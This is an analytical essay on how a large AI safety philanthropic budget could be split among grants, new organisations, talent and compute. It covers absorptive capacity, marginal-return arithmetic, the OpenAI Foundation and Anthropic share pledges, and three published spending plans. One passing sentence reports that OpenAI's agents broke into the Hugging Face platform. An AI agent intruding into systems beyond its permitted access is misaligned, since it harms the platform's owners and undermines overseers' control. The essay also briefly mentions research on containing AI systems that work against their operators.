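# How a large philanthropic budget for AI safety could be allocated across grants, new organisations and compute reserves

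## What a large AI safety budget can buy and what limits it

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether people misuse AI systems or lose control of them. Technical researchers study how to make these systems do what people intend, design ways to contain those that don't, and test them for dangerous abilities. Others work on law, policy and security, or bring new people into the field.

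Companies and governments pay for some AI safety work, and philanthropists pay for much of the rest. Unlike small donors, a philanthropist with hundreds of millions or billions of dollars can't spend it all both quickly and well on a single use. There are five main candidates for the money.

The most obvious use of the money is a grant to an existing group. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's funding, reports that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, and by far the field's largest funder) granted Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems from doing damage even if they work against their operators. Such grants can also be small. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, lists $500,000 for a team at the research group FAR.AI, as part of work on AI systems that persuade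 people toward harmful ends.

A funder can also pay for new organisations that do research, testing or policy work themselves. Coefficient has put up $10 million for an institute that the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. In September 2026 it invited founders to propose more, with funding from $200,000 for an early idea to $200 million or more for an organisation ready to grow.

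Meta-level grantmaking pays for finding, judging and creating opportunities for other people, and for the grants that follow. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds mainly for the investor Jaan Tallinn, does this partly by regranting, which means giving chosen individuals their own budgets to award. According to Manifund, around 40 people each hold roughly $400,000 to $500,000, about $20 million together. Judging grants costs little compared with the sums awarded. Lightcone Commons, a new pooled grant round, charges 5 per cent on top of grants, which would come to at most about $2.25 million on the $45 million it expects to grant in its first round. Grant evaluation will never absorb a billion dollars, but it determines how much the other uses can absorb.

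A large budget can also fund the talent pipeline, meaning the courses, fellowships and first jobs through which people enter the field. In 2025 Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation and now also makes grants.

The last use is compute, the processing power that researchers need to train, run and experiment on AI systems. A compute reserve is money, contracts or chips set aside now so that safety researchers can use compute later. The closest recent example is a gift in kind from the chipmaker Nvidia, which in October 2026 committed compute "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. A donor that doesn't make chips would have to buy the equivalent compute.

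### Why the money runs into limits

Absorptive capacity is the amount of money a field or organisation can spend in a given period before the value of each further dollar falls below the funder's bar. The bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which the funder will make a grant. A claim that the field "can't absorb" a billion dollars is therefore incomplete without a period and a bar.

Several shortages can limit what the money buys. Junior researchers are fairly plentiful, but senior ones are scarce, and each can supervise only so many newcomers before the quality of the work drops. An organisation with spare money may therefore turn away promising people because nobody has time to train them. Managers are also scarce. A group that can't find a good head of operations can't take on the researchers that person would have supported. Candidates for such roles tend to lack either experience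 or, if they come from outside the field, commitment to the mission. It is less clear whether founders are scarce. Some organisations have searched a long time for a leader, but there is no solid data, and no incubator appears to have reported a lack of promising founders.

There are few grant evaluators, perhaps 30 to 60 in the world, which limits how carefully they can assess applications. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) writes that he has judged applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times. In 2024 and 2025, he could not seriously investigate every application that looked exciting, despite working well beyond the required hours. His account also shows how quickly the constraint can change. In 2021 he struggled to find worthy applications, but by 2025 the good ones were outgrowing the fund's ability to support them.

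Lack of money still sometimes keeps projects from being funded. Manifund reports that a $1 million round by grantmaking.ai, a small initiative it hosts, drew 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, and the money covered 33 of them at about $30,000 each. This is some evidence that the field still has projects worth funding. However, the other 58 might not meet a large funder's standards, and funding them all at the same size would take less than $2 million.

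Good research questions also run short, and would do so even if every researcher were equally able. The first hundred people in a field can take the most important problems, which leaves less important ones for those who join when nine hundred are already at work.

Organisations also take time to grow. BlueDot's chief executive said in October 2026 that it had grown from 6 people to 20 in six months and would reach around 50 over the next year. That is very fast for a nonprofit, but still tiny relative to a billion-dollar budget. Grant decisions are slow too. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, closed two calls for AI safety proposals in May 2026, with decisions due that summer. According to Manifund, it had announced no awards from either by 1 November.

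In politics, additional spending may even do more harm than good. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups in Washington can take large new sums, and that channelling money through too few of them, too visibly, rouses opponents and frightens candidates away from the subject. His argument rests on political judgement rather than measurement, but he can point to recent industry spending that led candidates to stop commenting on AI.

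How quickly more money helps depends on which shortage is limiting the field. A funder can hire more evaluators within about a year. Training junior staff to lead a research team takes longer, and a larger grant does little to speed it up.

### Dividing a budget by its last dollar

The average return on spending is the total good done so far divided by the number of dollars spent. The marginal return is the good done by the next dollar. Suppose a training programme has spent $10 million and produced 100 working researchers, at $100,000 each. If it has already admitted the best applicants, the next $10 million may produce only 40, at $250,000 each. A new donor should care about the $250,000 figure, because other people have already paid for the places that cost $100,000.

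The gap between the two may be large in AI safety. According to one rough estimate from 2026, the opportunities still open are several times less effective than the average of current spending, and doubling the yearly rate of spending would cut marginal effectiveness by about another half. The estimate comes without a calculation, so it is best read as an informed guess.

A funder should divide its budget so that the last dollar spent on each use it funds does the same amount of good. If the last dollar in research does more good than the last dollar in training, the funder should move money from training to research until the two are equal, at which point no further transfer helps. A use should get nothing if even its first dollar would do less good than the last dollar spent elsewhere.

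Economists often represent diminishing returns with a logarithm. Let S be all funders' total spending on a use, in millions of dollars, and let w be a weight for the use's importance. The value produced is w × ln(S), and the marginal return is w/S. Each doubling of spending adds the same amount of value and halves the marginal return, which matches the guess above.

Suppose research grants have a weight of 3 and already receive $90 million a year from other funders, while training has a weight of 1 and receives $10 million. A new funder with $100 million should give the first $20 million to training, even though research has three times the weight, because the marginal return per million dollars is 1/10, or 0.1 units, in training and 3/90, or 0.033, in research. That brings training to $30 million and lowers its marginal return to 0.033. The remaining $80 million divides three to one between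 research and training, so the funder gives $60 million to research and $40 million to training in total. The last million in each yields 0.02 units.

| New money for research / training ($ millions) | Value added in research | Value added in training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 2.24 | 0 | 2.24 |
| 0 / 100 | 0 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 50 / 50 | 1.33 | 1.79 | 3.12 |
| 60 / 40 | 1.53 | 1.61 | 3.14 |

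An even split does almost as well as the best one, and the serious mistake is to leave an option out altogether. This is reassuring for a funder who can't know the weights precisely.

The same arithmetic can include the funding bar. Suppose the funder could save the money and expects a later use to yield 0.025 units per million. Research clears that bar until total spending on it reaches $120 million (3/120 = 0.025), and training until it reaches $40 million. The funder should then give $30 million to each and hold back the other $40 million. If the bar falls by half, both ceilings double and the funder should give out the whole $100 million now. Absorptive capacity therefore depends on both the field itself and how good the alternatives are, including waiting.

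Real returns to spending don't follow a smooth logarithmic curve. Half the money needed for a new institute may produce no institute. The uses also depend on one another. Training more people achieves little if no organisation has room for them, and a good evaluator raises the value of every grant they assess. The equal-marginal rule still applies if the funder counts these knock-on effects, but nobody has measured how returns change with spending on each use, so any actual division of the budget rests on judgement.

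### The present size of the field

If one person costs $400,000 a year, including salary, taxes, office space, management and ordinary computing, a billion dollars a year employs 2,500 people. That figure is high for a junior policy analyst and low for a senior machine-learning researcher, who may earn between $500,000 and $1 million at a large AI company before overheads.

The best current count of the field, from September 2025, is about 1,100 full-time equivalents. Its compiler listed organisations with the help of an AI search tool, then estimated the staff of each from its website. The total includes 620 people at 68 active technical organisations and 489 at 45 organisations working on governance, policy and advocacy. The count is too low in some respects and too high in others. It leaves out many academics, and people whose employers don't describe themselves as AI safety organisations.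 It lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where a member of the centre counted about 18. It also includes 25 people at a Cambridge institute, though someone who works there guesses that perhaps a quarter of the institute's work is relevant.

Even if the true number were twice as high, an extra billion dollars a year would pay for more people than now work in the field. The technical workforce grew by about 21 per cent a year between 2010 and 2025. At that rate, the whole field would take a little over six years to grow from 1,100 people to 3,600.

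Spending figures are even rougher. The 2026 estimate that supplied the guess about marginal effectiveness also includes a figure for annual spending by AI safety nonprofits, about $1 billion, again without showing how it was derived. Manifund estimates funding for each funder from public grant lists, job postings and announcements. Its figures add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected total of about $1.85 billion for 2026, so the $1 billion figure falls between the two.

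Both totals are approximate. Coefficient accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total, and its figures cover other catastrophic risks as well as AI. Some money appears twice, once when a funder gives it to a regranting body and again when that body passes it on. Longview Philanthropy's $200 million for 2026 comes from hiring materials that it has since taken down. Coefficient's public database, by contrast, understates its giving because it leaves out some very large grants, including the one to Redwood. Grants announced in one year often pay for two or three years of work, so these totals exceed what organisations spend in the same year.

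As a rough check, 1,100 people at $400,000 each would cost $440 million a year, and companies or governments pay some of those salaries. That is less than the money expected for 2026, probably because the field has grown since September 2025, the count misses some people, and some of the money has yet to fund any work.

### The legal forms of giving

How a donor holds money also limits what it can pay for. In the United States, a private foundation usually draws on one family or company, must pay out roughly 5 per cent of its investment assets each year and may not earmark grants for lobbying. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor gives irrevocably, takes the tax deduction at once and advises later on where the money goes, and federal law sets no deadline for passing it on. Most recipients are either 501(c)(3) or 501(c)(4) nonprofits. Gifts to a 501(c)(3) are tax-deductible,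 but the organisation may lobby only within limits and must stay out of election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) may lobby freely, but gifts to it are not deductible. A funder who wants to press for AI legislation must therefore keep some money out of foundations and donor-advised funds, and decide how much before claiming the deduction.

Legal form also affects how soon new wealth reaches the field. That wealth includes the holdings of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and staff, which Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put at roughly $370 billion, The Next Web reported. *AI safety philanthropic capital* models the coming inflow. In its model, the yearly amount for safety depends on when the holders can sell their shares, what kind of legal vehicle receives the proceeds, how quickly it pays out and which causes its managers choose.

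## The OpenAI Foundation and the Anthropic pledges

Most of the new wealth that could reach AI safety is stock in OpenAI and Anthropic. A nonprofit foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Anthropic's founders and employees have promised to give away a large part of their shares, and the company has set aside more. At Anthropic's late November 2026 price and an older valuation of OpenAI, these holdings are worth nearly $400 billion, about 200 times what Manifund expects AI safety to receive in 2026. Most of the money will probably go to other causes, and much of it can't move before the spring of 2027.

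### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation holds 26 per cent of OpenAI and appoints its board. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, values the stake at about $130 billion, but the New Indian Express dates that figure to OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. A $130 billion stake implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. At a valuation of $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $260 billion. Even the older figure exceeds the Gates Foundation's endowment.

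The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience. Its home page now lists three programmes: one for the life sciences, one for civil society and philanthropy, and one for AI resilience. The AI resilience programme funds technical ways to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks, and it is the only one of the three likely to fund AI safety. But "resilience" could include better security for hospitals and power grids as well as research on controlling AI systems.

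In September 2026, the foundation announced projects including public data for health research, AI forecasts for smallholder farmers and voice technology. These spread the benefits of AI but do little to make it safer. Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers on aligning AI systems with human intentions, joined the foundation's board the same month. His arrival may shift later grants towards safety, but it doesn't commit any money to it.

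The home page gives no sum for any programme, so any estimate of how much of the $25 billion will reach AI safety is a guess. If the foundation spent the money over ten years, gave half of it to resilience and spent a quarter of that half on AI safety, AI safety would get about $310 million a year. That is less than a third of what Manifund expects Coefficient to give in 2026 for AI and other catastrophic risks.

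### Founders, employees and the Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stock in the company. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the pledge was worth $112 billion at the price of the company's first public share sale.

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a separate programme, in which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity. It gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff. According to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock and the company would add about $53 billion, at $95 a share. Those sums imply an average match of 2.3 to 1, so roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the higher rate.

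In October 2026 the company announced a third source, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, and gave it 5 per cent of the company's shares. The board may add a further 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by 50 per cent above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offer price, which would put the next threshold near $124.50 a share.

| Source of giving | Shares (millions) | Value at $83 ($ billions) | Value at $87.64 ($ billions) |
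|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 | 70 | 74 |
| Employees' pledges | about 240 | 20 | 21 |
| Company match | about 560 | 46 | 49 |
| Co-founders' pledges | about 1,350 | 112 | 118 |
| Total | about 3,000 | 249 | 263 |

The share counts for the pledges and the match are approximate because they are derived from published dollar estimates. Anthropic says that about a fifth of its stock will go to public benefit in total, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public*. The counts above total slightly less, about 18 per cent of the company's stock at the end of June.

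The fund is the largest of these sources after the founders' pledges, but it may do little for AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps safety research in-house because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit. The announcement's main example of how the fund might be used is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It also mentions large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people.

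The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Unlike a private foundation, it has no yearly payout rule and, as The New Indian Express reports, does not have to make its tax filings public. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and has ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political gifts. By late November, it had not published rules for governing the fund or a timetable for payments. Control therefore rests with Anthropic's board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company can elect most of the directors, which gives the fund some independence from shareholders but not from Anthropic.

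Anthropic's other recent gifts also went mostly to causes outside AI safety. Canelakes lists $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area. The company did give $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, which shows that the ban on political spending covers only the fund's shares.

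### The November listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the company's value at that price at $1.1 trillion for existing shares, or $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which includes shares promised but not yet issued. Both figures are well below the $2 trillion that investors had discussed in October. The stock opened at $111.50, closed its first day at $97.17 and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November.

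Most people who have promised shares can't sell them yet. Existing holders usually agree to a lock-up, a period after a listing when they may not sell. For most Anthropic holders it lasts up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, and could end earlier after the company reports its first-quarter results. The co-founders must wait up to 365 days, although they can sell some of their shares after about 180. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day, as Dina (2026) also reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*.

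KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* notes that lock-ups prevent many employees from selling or giving away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some of those shares will then go into donor-advised funds, which can hold them indefinitely. A research group that plans its 2027 hiring around this money could easily be a year or more too early.

### From shares to yearly grants

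We can estimate what AI safety might receive each year by multiplying the value of a holding by the share its holder has pledged, the fraction of the pledge they are likely to fulfil, and the fraction of their gifts that will go to AI safety. We then divide the result by the number of years over which the money is paid out.

The co-founders' stock was worth about $148 billion at $87.64 a share. They have pledged 80 per cent of it, or $118 billion. If they fulfil 60 per cent of that, $71 billion reaches charity. If a fifth of that goes to AI safety over twenty years, the field gets about $700 million a year.

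| Holder | Stake or pledge ($ billions) | Fulfilled | Years | All causes, per year ($ billions) | Share for AI safety | AI safety, per year ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 130 | 100% | 20 | 6.5 | 5% | 0.3 |
| Public Benefit Fund | 74 | 90% | 20 | 3.3 | 5% | 0.2 |
| Employees and match | 70 | 80% | 10 | 5.6 | 25% | 1.4 |
| Co-founders | 118 | 60% | 20 | 3.5 | 20% | 0.7 |
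| Total | 392 | | | 19.0 | | 2.6 |

Only the first column of figures uses reported values. The rest are assumptions based on a few facts. The OpenAI Foundation already owns its shares, while the co-founders can still change their minds about giving. Employees lose the company's match if they don't give. Spending a holding over twenty years means paying out 5 per cent of it each year, which is about the legal minimum for a private foundation.

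The share for AI safety is the least certain figure, and nobody has published a percentage. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested that much of the money would go to AI safety and to organisations linked with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. But effective altruists also give heavily to global health and animal welfare.

The result is therefore very sensitive to the assumptions. If valuations fall by half, the safety shares are half as large and donors take twice as long to spend the money, AI safety gets about $330 million a year. If valuations hold, the safety shares double and donors spend twice as fast, it gets more than $10 billion. The middle estimate of $2.6 billion exceeds the total Manifund expects the field to receive in 2026. At $400,000 a person, it would pay for 6,500 people, about six times the number in the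 2025 count.

Two better-known forecasts are much larger because they cover every cause. Ransohoff expects AI wealth to add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to philanthropy. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects about $40 billion, which he compares to the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that Berger's figure assumes both Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

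The lower forecasts can be reconciled with the table. Ransohoff's $37 billion a year is a tenth of the $370 billion in holdings she counted. A tenth of the table's $392 billion would be $39 billion, close to Berger's number. The table's annual total for all causes is only half as large because it allows for broken pledges and assumes that most holders spend over twenty years rather than ten. At a tenth a year, Ransohoff's upper figure would require holdings of $1 trillion. These estimates cover all causes, not just AI safety. If AI safety gets 14 per cent of the total, as in the table, Berger's $40 billion would bring it about $5.5 billion a year.

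A donor who already has cash should take this expected inflow into account. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting biological threats at the nonprofit SecureBio, argued in December 2025 that money is worth more now if a great deal more will arrive next year. The logarithmic model in the previous section supports this. If the inflow doubles yearly spending, a dollar spent beforehand does twice as much good as one spent afterwards. The argument weakens if new organisations expand the room for good grants as fast as the money grows, or if later money can buy something much better, such as the AI labour that Forethought argues donors should save for.

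### Promises that may not bind

Canelakes reports that Anthropic's filing describes the co-founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not yet decided when to give, how much and to whom. Employees, by contrast, can't take their gifts back once the shares reach a charity or donor-advised fund.

History gives some reason for doubt. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". David Callahan, founder of the publication Inside Philanthropy, says in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that very rich people are busy and often give little in the early years. He still expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually, as does the Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar, who is otherwise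 a harsh critic of effective altruism.

Anthropic's staff also have reasons to give sooner than the people who made earlier technology fortunes. Many believe AI will change the world within years, so waiting until retirement looks like a mistake. Employees on the higher matching rate can also turn one donated share into four for charity, and Anthropic had already reserved more than 550 million shares for the match. These points apply less to the co-founders, whose pledges are larger and much easier to revoke.

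Charities linked to effective altruism have lost promised money before, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its Future Fund collapsed in 2022. Kaufman thinks this case is different because courts would have no reason to claw back gifts of honestly earned stock, even if the AI industry failed. He is probably right about money that charities have already received. But a charity that had hired staff because of a pledge would still have trouble paying them if the stock collapsed before the gift arrived.

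### Giving that falls with AI stocks

The co-founders' pledge shows how quickly the sums can change. Transformer valued it at about $38 billion in March 2026. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued it at nearly $80 billion by late October, based on the latest private share price, and the listing raised it to $112 billion. The founders had pledged the same share of their stock throughout, but the stock had become more valuable.

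The value can fall as fast as it rises. About 3 billion shares are intended for giving, so each $1 drop in Anthropic's share price reduces their value by about $3 billion. The estimates for the fund, the employees and the match alone fell by $12 billion between 19 and 23 November.

The company's finances make a much bigger drop possible. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, but had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Those commitments would become a heavy burden if revenue grew more slowly than planned. Analysts' early estimates were mostly optimistic, ranging from a fair value of $92 a share to a two-year target of $155, but AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reports that some investors fear an AI bubble.

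Having several donors does little to protect a charity when they all own the same kind of asset. A crash in Anthropic's stock would hit all of its employee donors at once, even if they make their giving decisions separately. OpenAI's foundation would probably suffer too, since bad news for one AI company often hurts the others. Coefficient is also partly exposed. Its main backers, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, invested early in Anthropic and later moved their stake to a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit personally, but the stake's charitable value still depends on the share price. Much of their fortune came from Facebook, so Coefficient doesn't depend on AI stocks alone.

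Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Redwood Research, one of the groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, depends heavily on Coefficient's grants. Future groups like it may depend even more on AI wealth.

This link between funding and AI stocks can be useful. If AI advances very quickly, the stocks will probably rise and safety work will have more money when it needs it most. Some donors deliberately hold such assets for this reason, which is called mission hedging. If AI progress stalls, the budget shrinks, but the danger may shrink too. The hedge fails when stocks fall for some other reason, such as high interest rates, cheaper competitors or a strict new safety law. AI systems could then remain just as dangerous while the budget for studying them collapsed.

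Donors can reduce this risk by selling some stock soon after the lock-ups end and paying for several years of work in advance. They give up any later gains on the shares they sell, but the recipient can hire without depending on the share price.

### Recipients that can't take the money

Some of the most useful AI safety organisations test models made by the companies whose wealth would fund them. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be, told Transformer that it accepts no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. METR added that it has usually been stricter in practice, and has turned down donations to protect both its impartiality and its reputation for impartiality.

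Other groups take different approaches to money from AI companies and their employees. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. As of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no published policies on gifts from those companies' employees. The Tarbell Center, which publishes Transformer and supports journalism about AI, does not accept gifts from AI developers or their staff.

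Anthropic already faces this problem. In February 2026 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it says it will follow to manage dangerous capabilities, and called for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, then pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer with no Anthropic stock and no contract with the company could still get a third of its budget from people whose wealth depends on Anthropic's share price.

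Passing the money through an intermediary such as Coefficient helps somewhat, because the employee no longer chooses the recipient and a reviewer needn't fear that one unwelcome report will drive away a donor. But if the intermediary relies on Anthropic stock, the reviewer still has a reason to avoid harming the company. An endowment would be safer if the charity sold the shares and the donor kept no say over the proceeds. The organisations that most need independence should still look first to donors without large AI holdings.

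### Whose view of safety the money supports

Even donors who never interfere with their grantees decide whom to fund. Transformer suggests that Anthropic's employees will favour groups whose work suits the company's approach, such as those that run evaluations, do alignment research or propose moderate regulation. Groups that want to stop or sharply slow AI development, such as PauseAI and MIRI, would get much less. Karnofsky has argued for measures that let companies reduce risk without slowing down.

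Critics worry that people who chose to work at Anthropic already believe that a careful company should build powerful AI, and will find research based on that belief more persuasive, even if they aren't knowingly protecting their shares. Many staff at safety nonprofits have the same background in effective altruism, which makes the shared assumptions harder to notice. Nonprofits may then adapt to the donors. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofit organisations at Cornell, told The New Indian Express that they "tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is". Even honest work could lose public trust if opponents can describe the groups behind it as a lobbying arm of Anthropic's shareholders.

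Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, says this bias already exists and has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. A refusal is weak evidence by itself, since a funder may think a campaign won't work. Transformer, which reported the accusation, receives most of its funding from Coefficient.

Defenders of the money have several replies. Wenar would welcome gifts from employees who want to improve their own industry, because they understand it better than most other causes. Anthropic's leaders have also supported measures that could cost the company money. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, and the company's gifts to Public First Action support new rules for AI companies. Coefficient acknowledged in October 2025 that it holds too large a share of AI safety funding and asked other donors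 to correct its blind spots.

That last reply depends on how far the new donors make their own choices. If thousands of employees each pick their own causes, they may support a wider range of work than Coefficient does now. If most of them give their money to Coefficient or to similar advisers such as Longview, a few people will decide where it goes and the field could become narrower. The second outcome seems more likely, because busy employees who suddenly become rich have good reason to rely on advisers.

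There is still little evidence of bias, because most of the money hasn't been distributed. It would take several years of grant records to show whether Anthropic's donors neglect strong work that threatens the company. A funder without AI stock needn't wait for those records. It can give first to reviewers that refuse Anthropic's money and to capable critics whom Anthropic's employees are unlikely to fund, because those grants are least likely to replace money from other donors.

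## Three published plans for spending a billion dollars or more

Grants to independent reviewers and critics would use only a small part of a billion-dollar budget. Three published plans propose uses for much larger sums. One, at least five years old, divides $1 billion over ten years, with most of it going to grants and a compute reserve. Another, from November 2025, lists several uses and estimates how much money each could absorb. The most recent, from 2026, would put billions into media and politics, because its author thinks research can't absorb that much.

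### A ten-year budget

The main concern behind the ten-year budget is that money will go to people who are good at winning grants rather than people who do useful work, so existing groups would get only about $2 million a year. A group with more money than it needs decides for itself how to use the surplus, which in effect lets the group, rather than the donor, choose what to fund. The budget instead proposes setting up a new research organisation and a grantmaking body, with the grantmaking body working alongside existing groups.

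| Use | Per year ($ millions) | Over ten years ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to existing groups | 2 | 20 |
| Moving experts from neighbouring fields into safety | no figure | no figure |
| A new research organisation of up to 50 people | 5 | 50 |
| Preparing to use compute | 0.4 | 4 |
| Compute reserve | | 100–200 |
| Grantmaking body: staff | 3 | 30 |
| Grantmaking body: money for opportunities it finds | 30 | 300 |
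| University courses and textbooks: staff | 2 | 20 |
| University courses and textbooks: grants | 4 | 40 |
| Total | 46.4 | 564–664 |

The recurring items come to $46.4 million a year, or $464 million over the decade, and the compute reserve adds $100 million to $200 million. The full cost would be somewhat higher because the author gives no figure for recruiting experts from neighbouring fields, though some of that cost may be included in the new research organisation's budget.

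The author concludes that only about 60 per cent of a billion dollars could go to uses with good marginal returns. That percentage is the total of the list divided by a billion, so it is only as reliable as the estimates for each item. The largest item, money for opportunities that nobody had found yet, makes up nearly two-thirds of the recurring spending. The author suggests promoting alignment research in China and showing companies such as Google how they could contribute, but doesn't estimate what either would cost. The total would fall to between $364 million and $464 million if the grantmaking body found only $10 million of good opportunities a year, and would rise to roughly the whole billion if it found $70 million a year.

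Costs have also changed. The budget allows $5 million a year for 50 people, or $100,000 each. At $400,000 each, the same organisation would cost $20 million a year, adding $150 million to the ten-year total. The $2 million for existing groups looks even more dated, since Coefficient's grant to Redwood alone works out at about $35 million a year. Either the field can use far more money than it once could, or the original figure was too low.

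The remaining $336 million to $436 million would probably go to a large hierarchical nonprofit. It would try to turn ordinary philosophers, mathematicians and software engineers into alignment researchers, either by paying them or by making the subject glamorous. The author worries that bad ideas could become popular there, and that the funder might need very tight control over the money to stop them. At today's costs, the nonprofit's yearly budget of $34 million to $44 million would employ about 85 to 110 people, so it wouldn't be especially large.

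How much this matters depends on whether anyone can tell good safety research from bad. *How to turn money into AI safety?*, an essay on the field's bottlenecks, argues that a single top-down vision suits engineering problems, which a leader can break into parts, but that AI safety hasn't reached that stage. One reader added that a funder who spends heavily without knowing exactly what to look for will teach people to look good to funders. Another replied that small budgets do this too, because every rejection pushes an idealistic applicant towards whatever grantmakers seem to want.

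The reply is a good argument for generous grants to people who already care about the problem. It is a weaker argument for the hierarchical nonprofit, because many of its recruits would join for the pay or prestige and would have less idealism to protect. Tight control over the money wouldn't solve this if those in charge can't recognise good work, because staff would learn to please them.

The nonprofit would still have one advantage over a grantmaker, because its managers would see their staff's work every day. In the essay's example, a grantmaker comes close to this by having a long conversation with an applicant every day for a week. An evaluator who gave each applicant a full week could assess perhaps 45 a year. At that rate, the 581 applications to grantmaking.ai's round would have occupied 13 evaluators for a year, at a cost of about $5.2 million, to give away $1 million. Scrutiny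 this close makes sense only for large grants or a short list of finalists. The essay suggests that for small grants, lowering the standard and accepting more failures may be cheaper.

### Ceilings for a larger sum

The November 2025 list deals with sums several times larger. Its author doesn't recommend these uses today and thinks donors have much better options. The list shows the minimum that money could still buy after those options were fully funded, even if nobody founded new organisations.

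| Use | Ceiling | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Very high salaries | $7 billion a year | 50 people at $100 million and 200 at $10 million |
| Public awareness | $500 million a year | A judgement between the budgets of an anti-smoking campaign and Coca-Cola |
| Compute for safety experiments | $100 million a year | A rough guess |
| Protective masks for everyone in the US | about $3 billion once | Three $3 masks for each of 350 million people |
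| US residence for foreign researchers | $100 million once | $1 million each for about 100 people |
| Rewards for AI systems that report misbehaviour | almost unlimited | Small experiments |
| Compute for AI systems that do safety research | almost unlimited, later | A forecast |
| Paying AI companies to adopt cheap safety measures | no figure | None |

The yearly items with a spending limit total $7.6 billion, of which salaries make up 92 per cent. The rest come to $600 million, less than a quarter of the $2.6 billion a year that new AI wealth might bring to safety on mid-range assumptions. The list therefore shows how to spend several billion dollars a year well only if very high salaries are a good use of money, or if one of the items without a spending limit works.

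None of the uses without a limit is ready for that much money. A donor can always offer AI systems a bigger reward for reporting misbehaviour, by themselves or other systems, but nobody has shown that this produces more or better reports. The case for buying AI labour depends on whether AI systems can do useful safety research, and in November 2025 the author thought they couldn't. The problem with paying AI companies to improve safety is that a company as rich as Anthropic can pay for cheap measures itself, such as better guards at a data centre, while a philanthropist probably can't afford expensive ones.

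The estimate for masks has a firmer basis because it is calculated from a price and a population. The masks would protect people if someone used AI to design a dangerous pathogen. Three masks each for 350 million people at $3 apiece would cost $3.15 billion, excluding storage, distribution and replacement. The estimate covers only cost, so a donor would have to compare masks with other defences against pandemics, such as earlier detection, before concluding that they meet the funding bar.

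The residence permits are "gold cards", which the US government sells for $1 million. The figure of a hundred eligible researchers is a guess, equal to about a tenth of the 2025 count of people in the field. A card costs as much as employing someone for two and a half years, so it is worth buying for a researcher who would otherwise have to leave the country or give up founding an organisation, but not for one who would just find it convenient.

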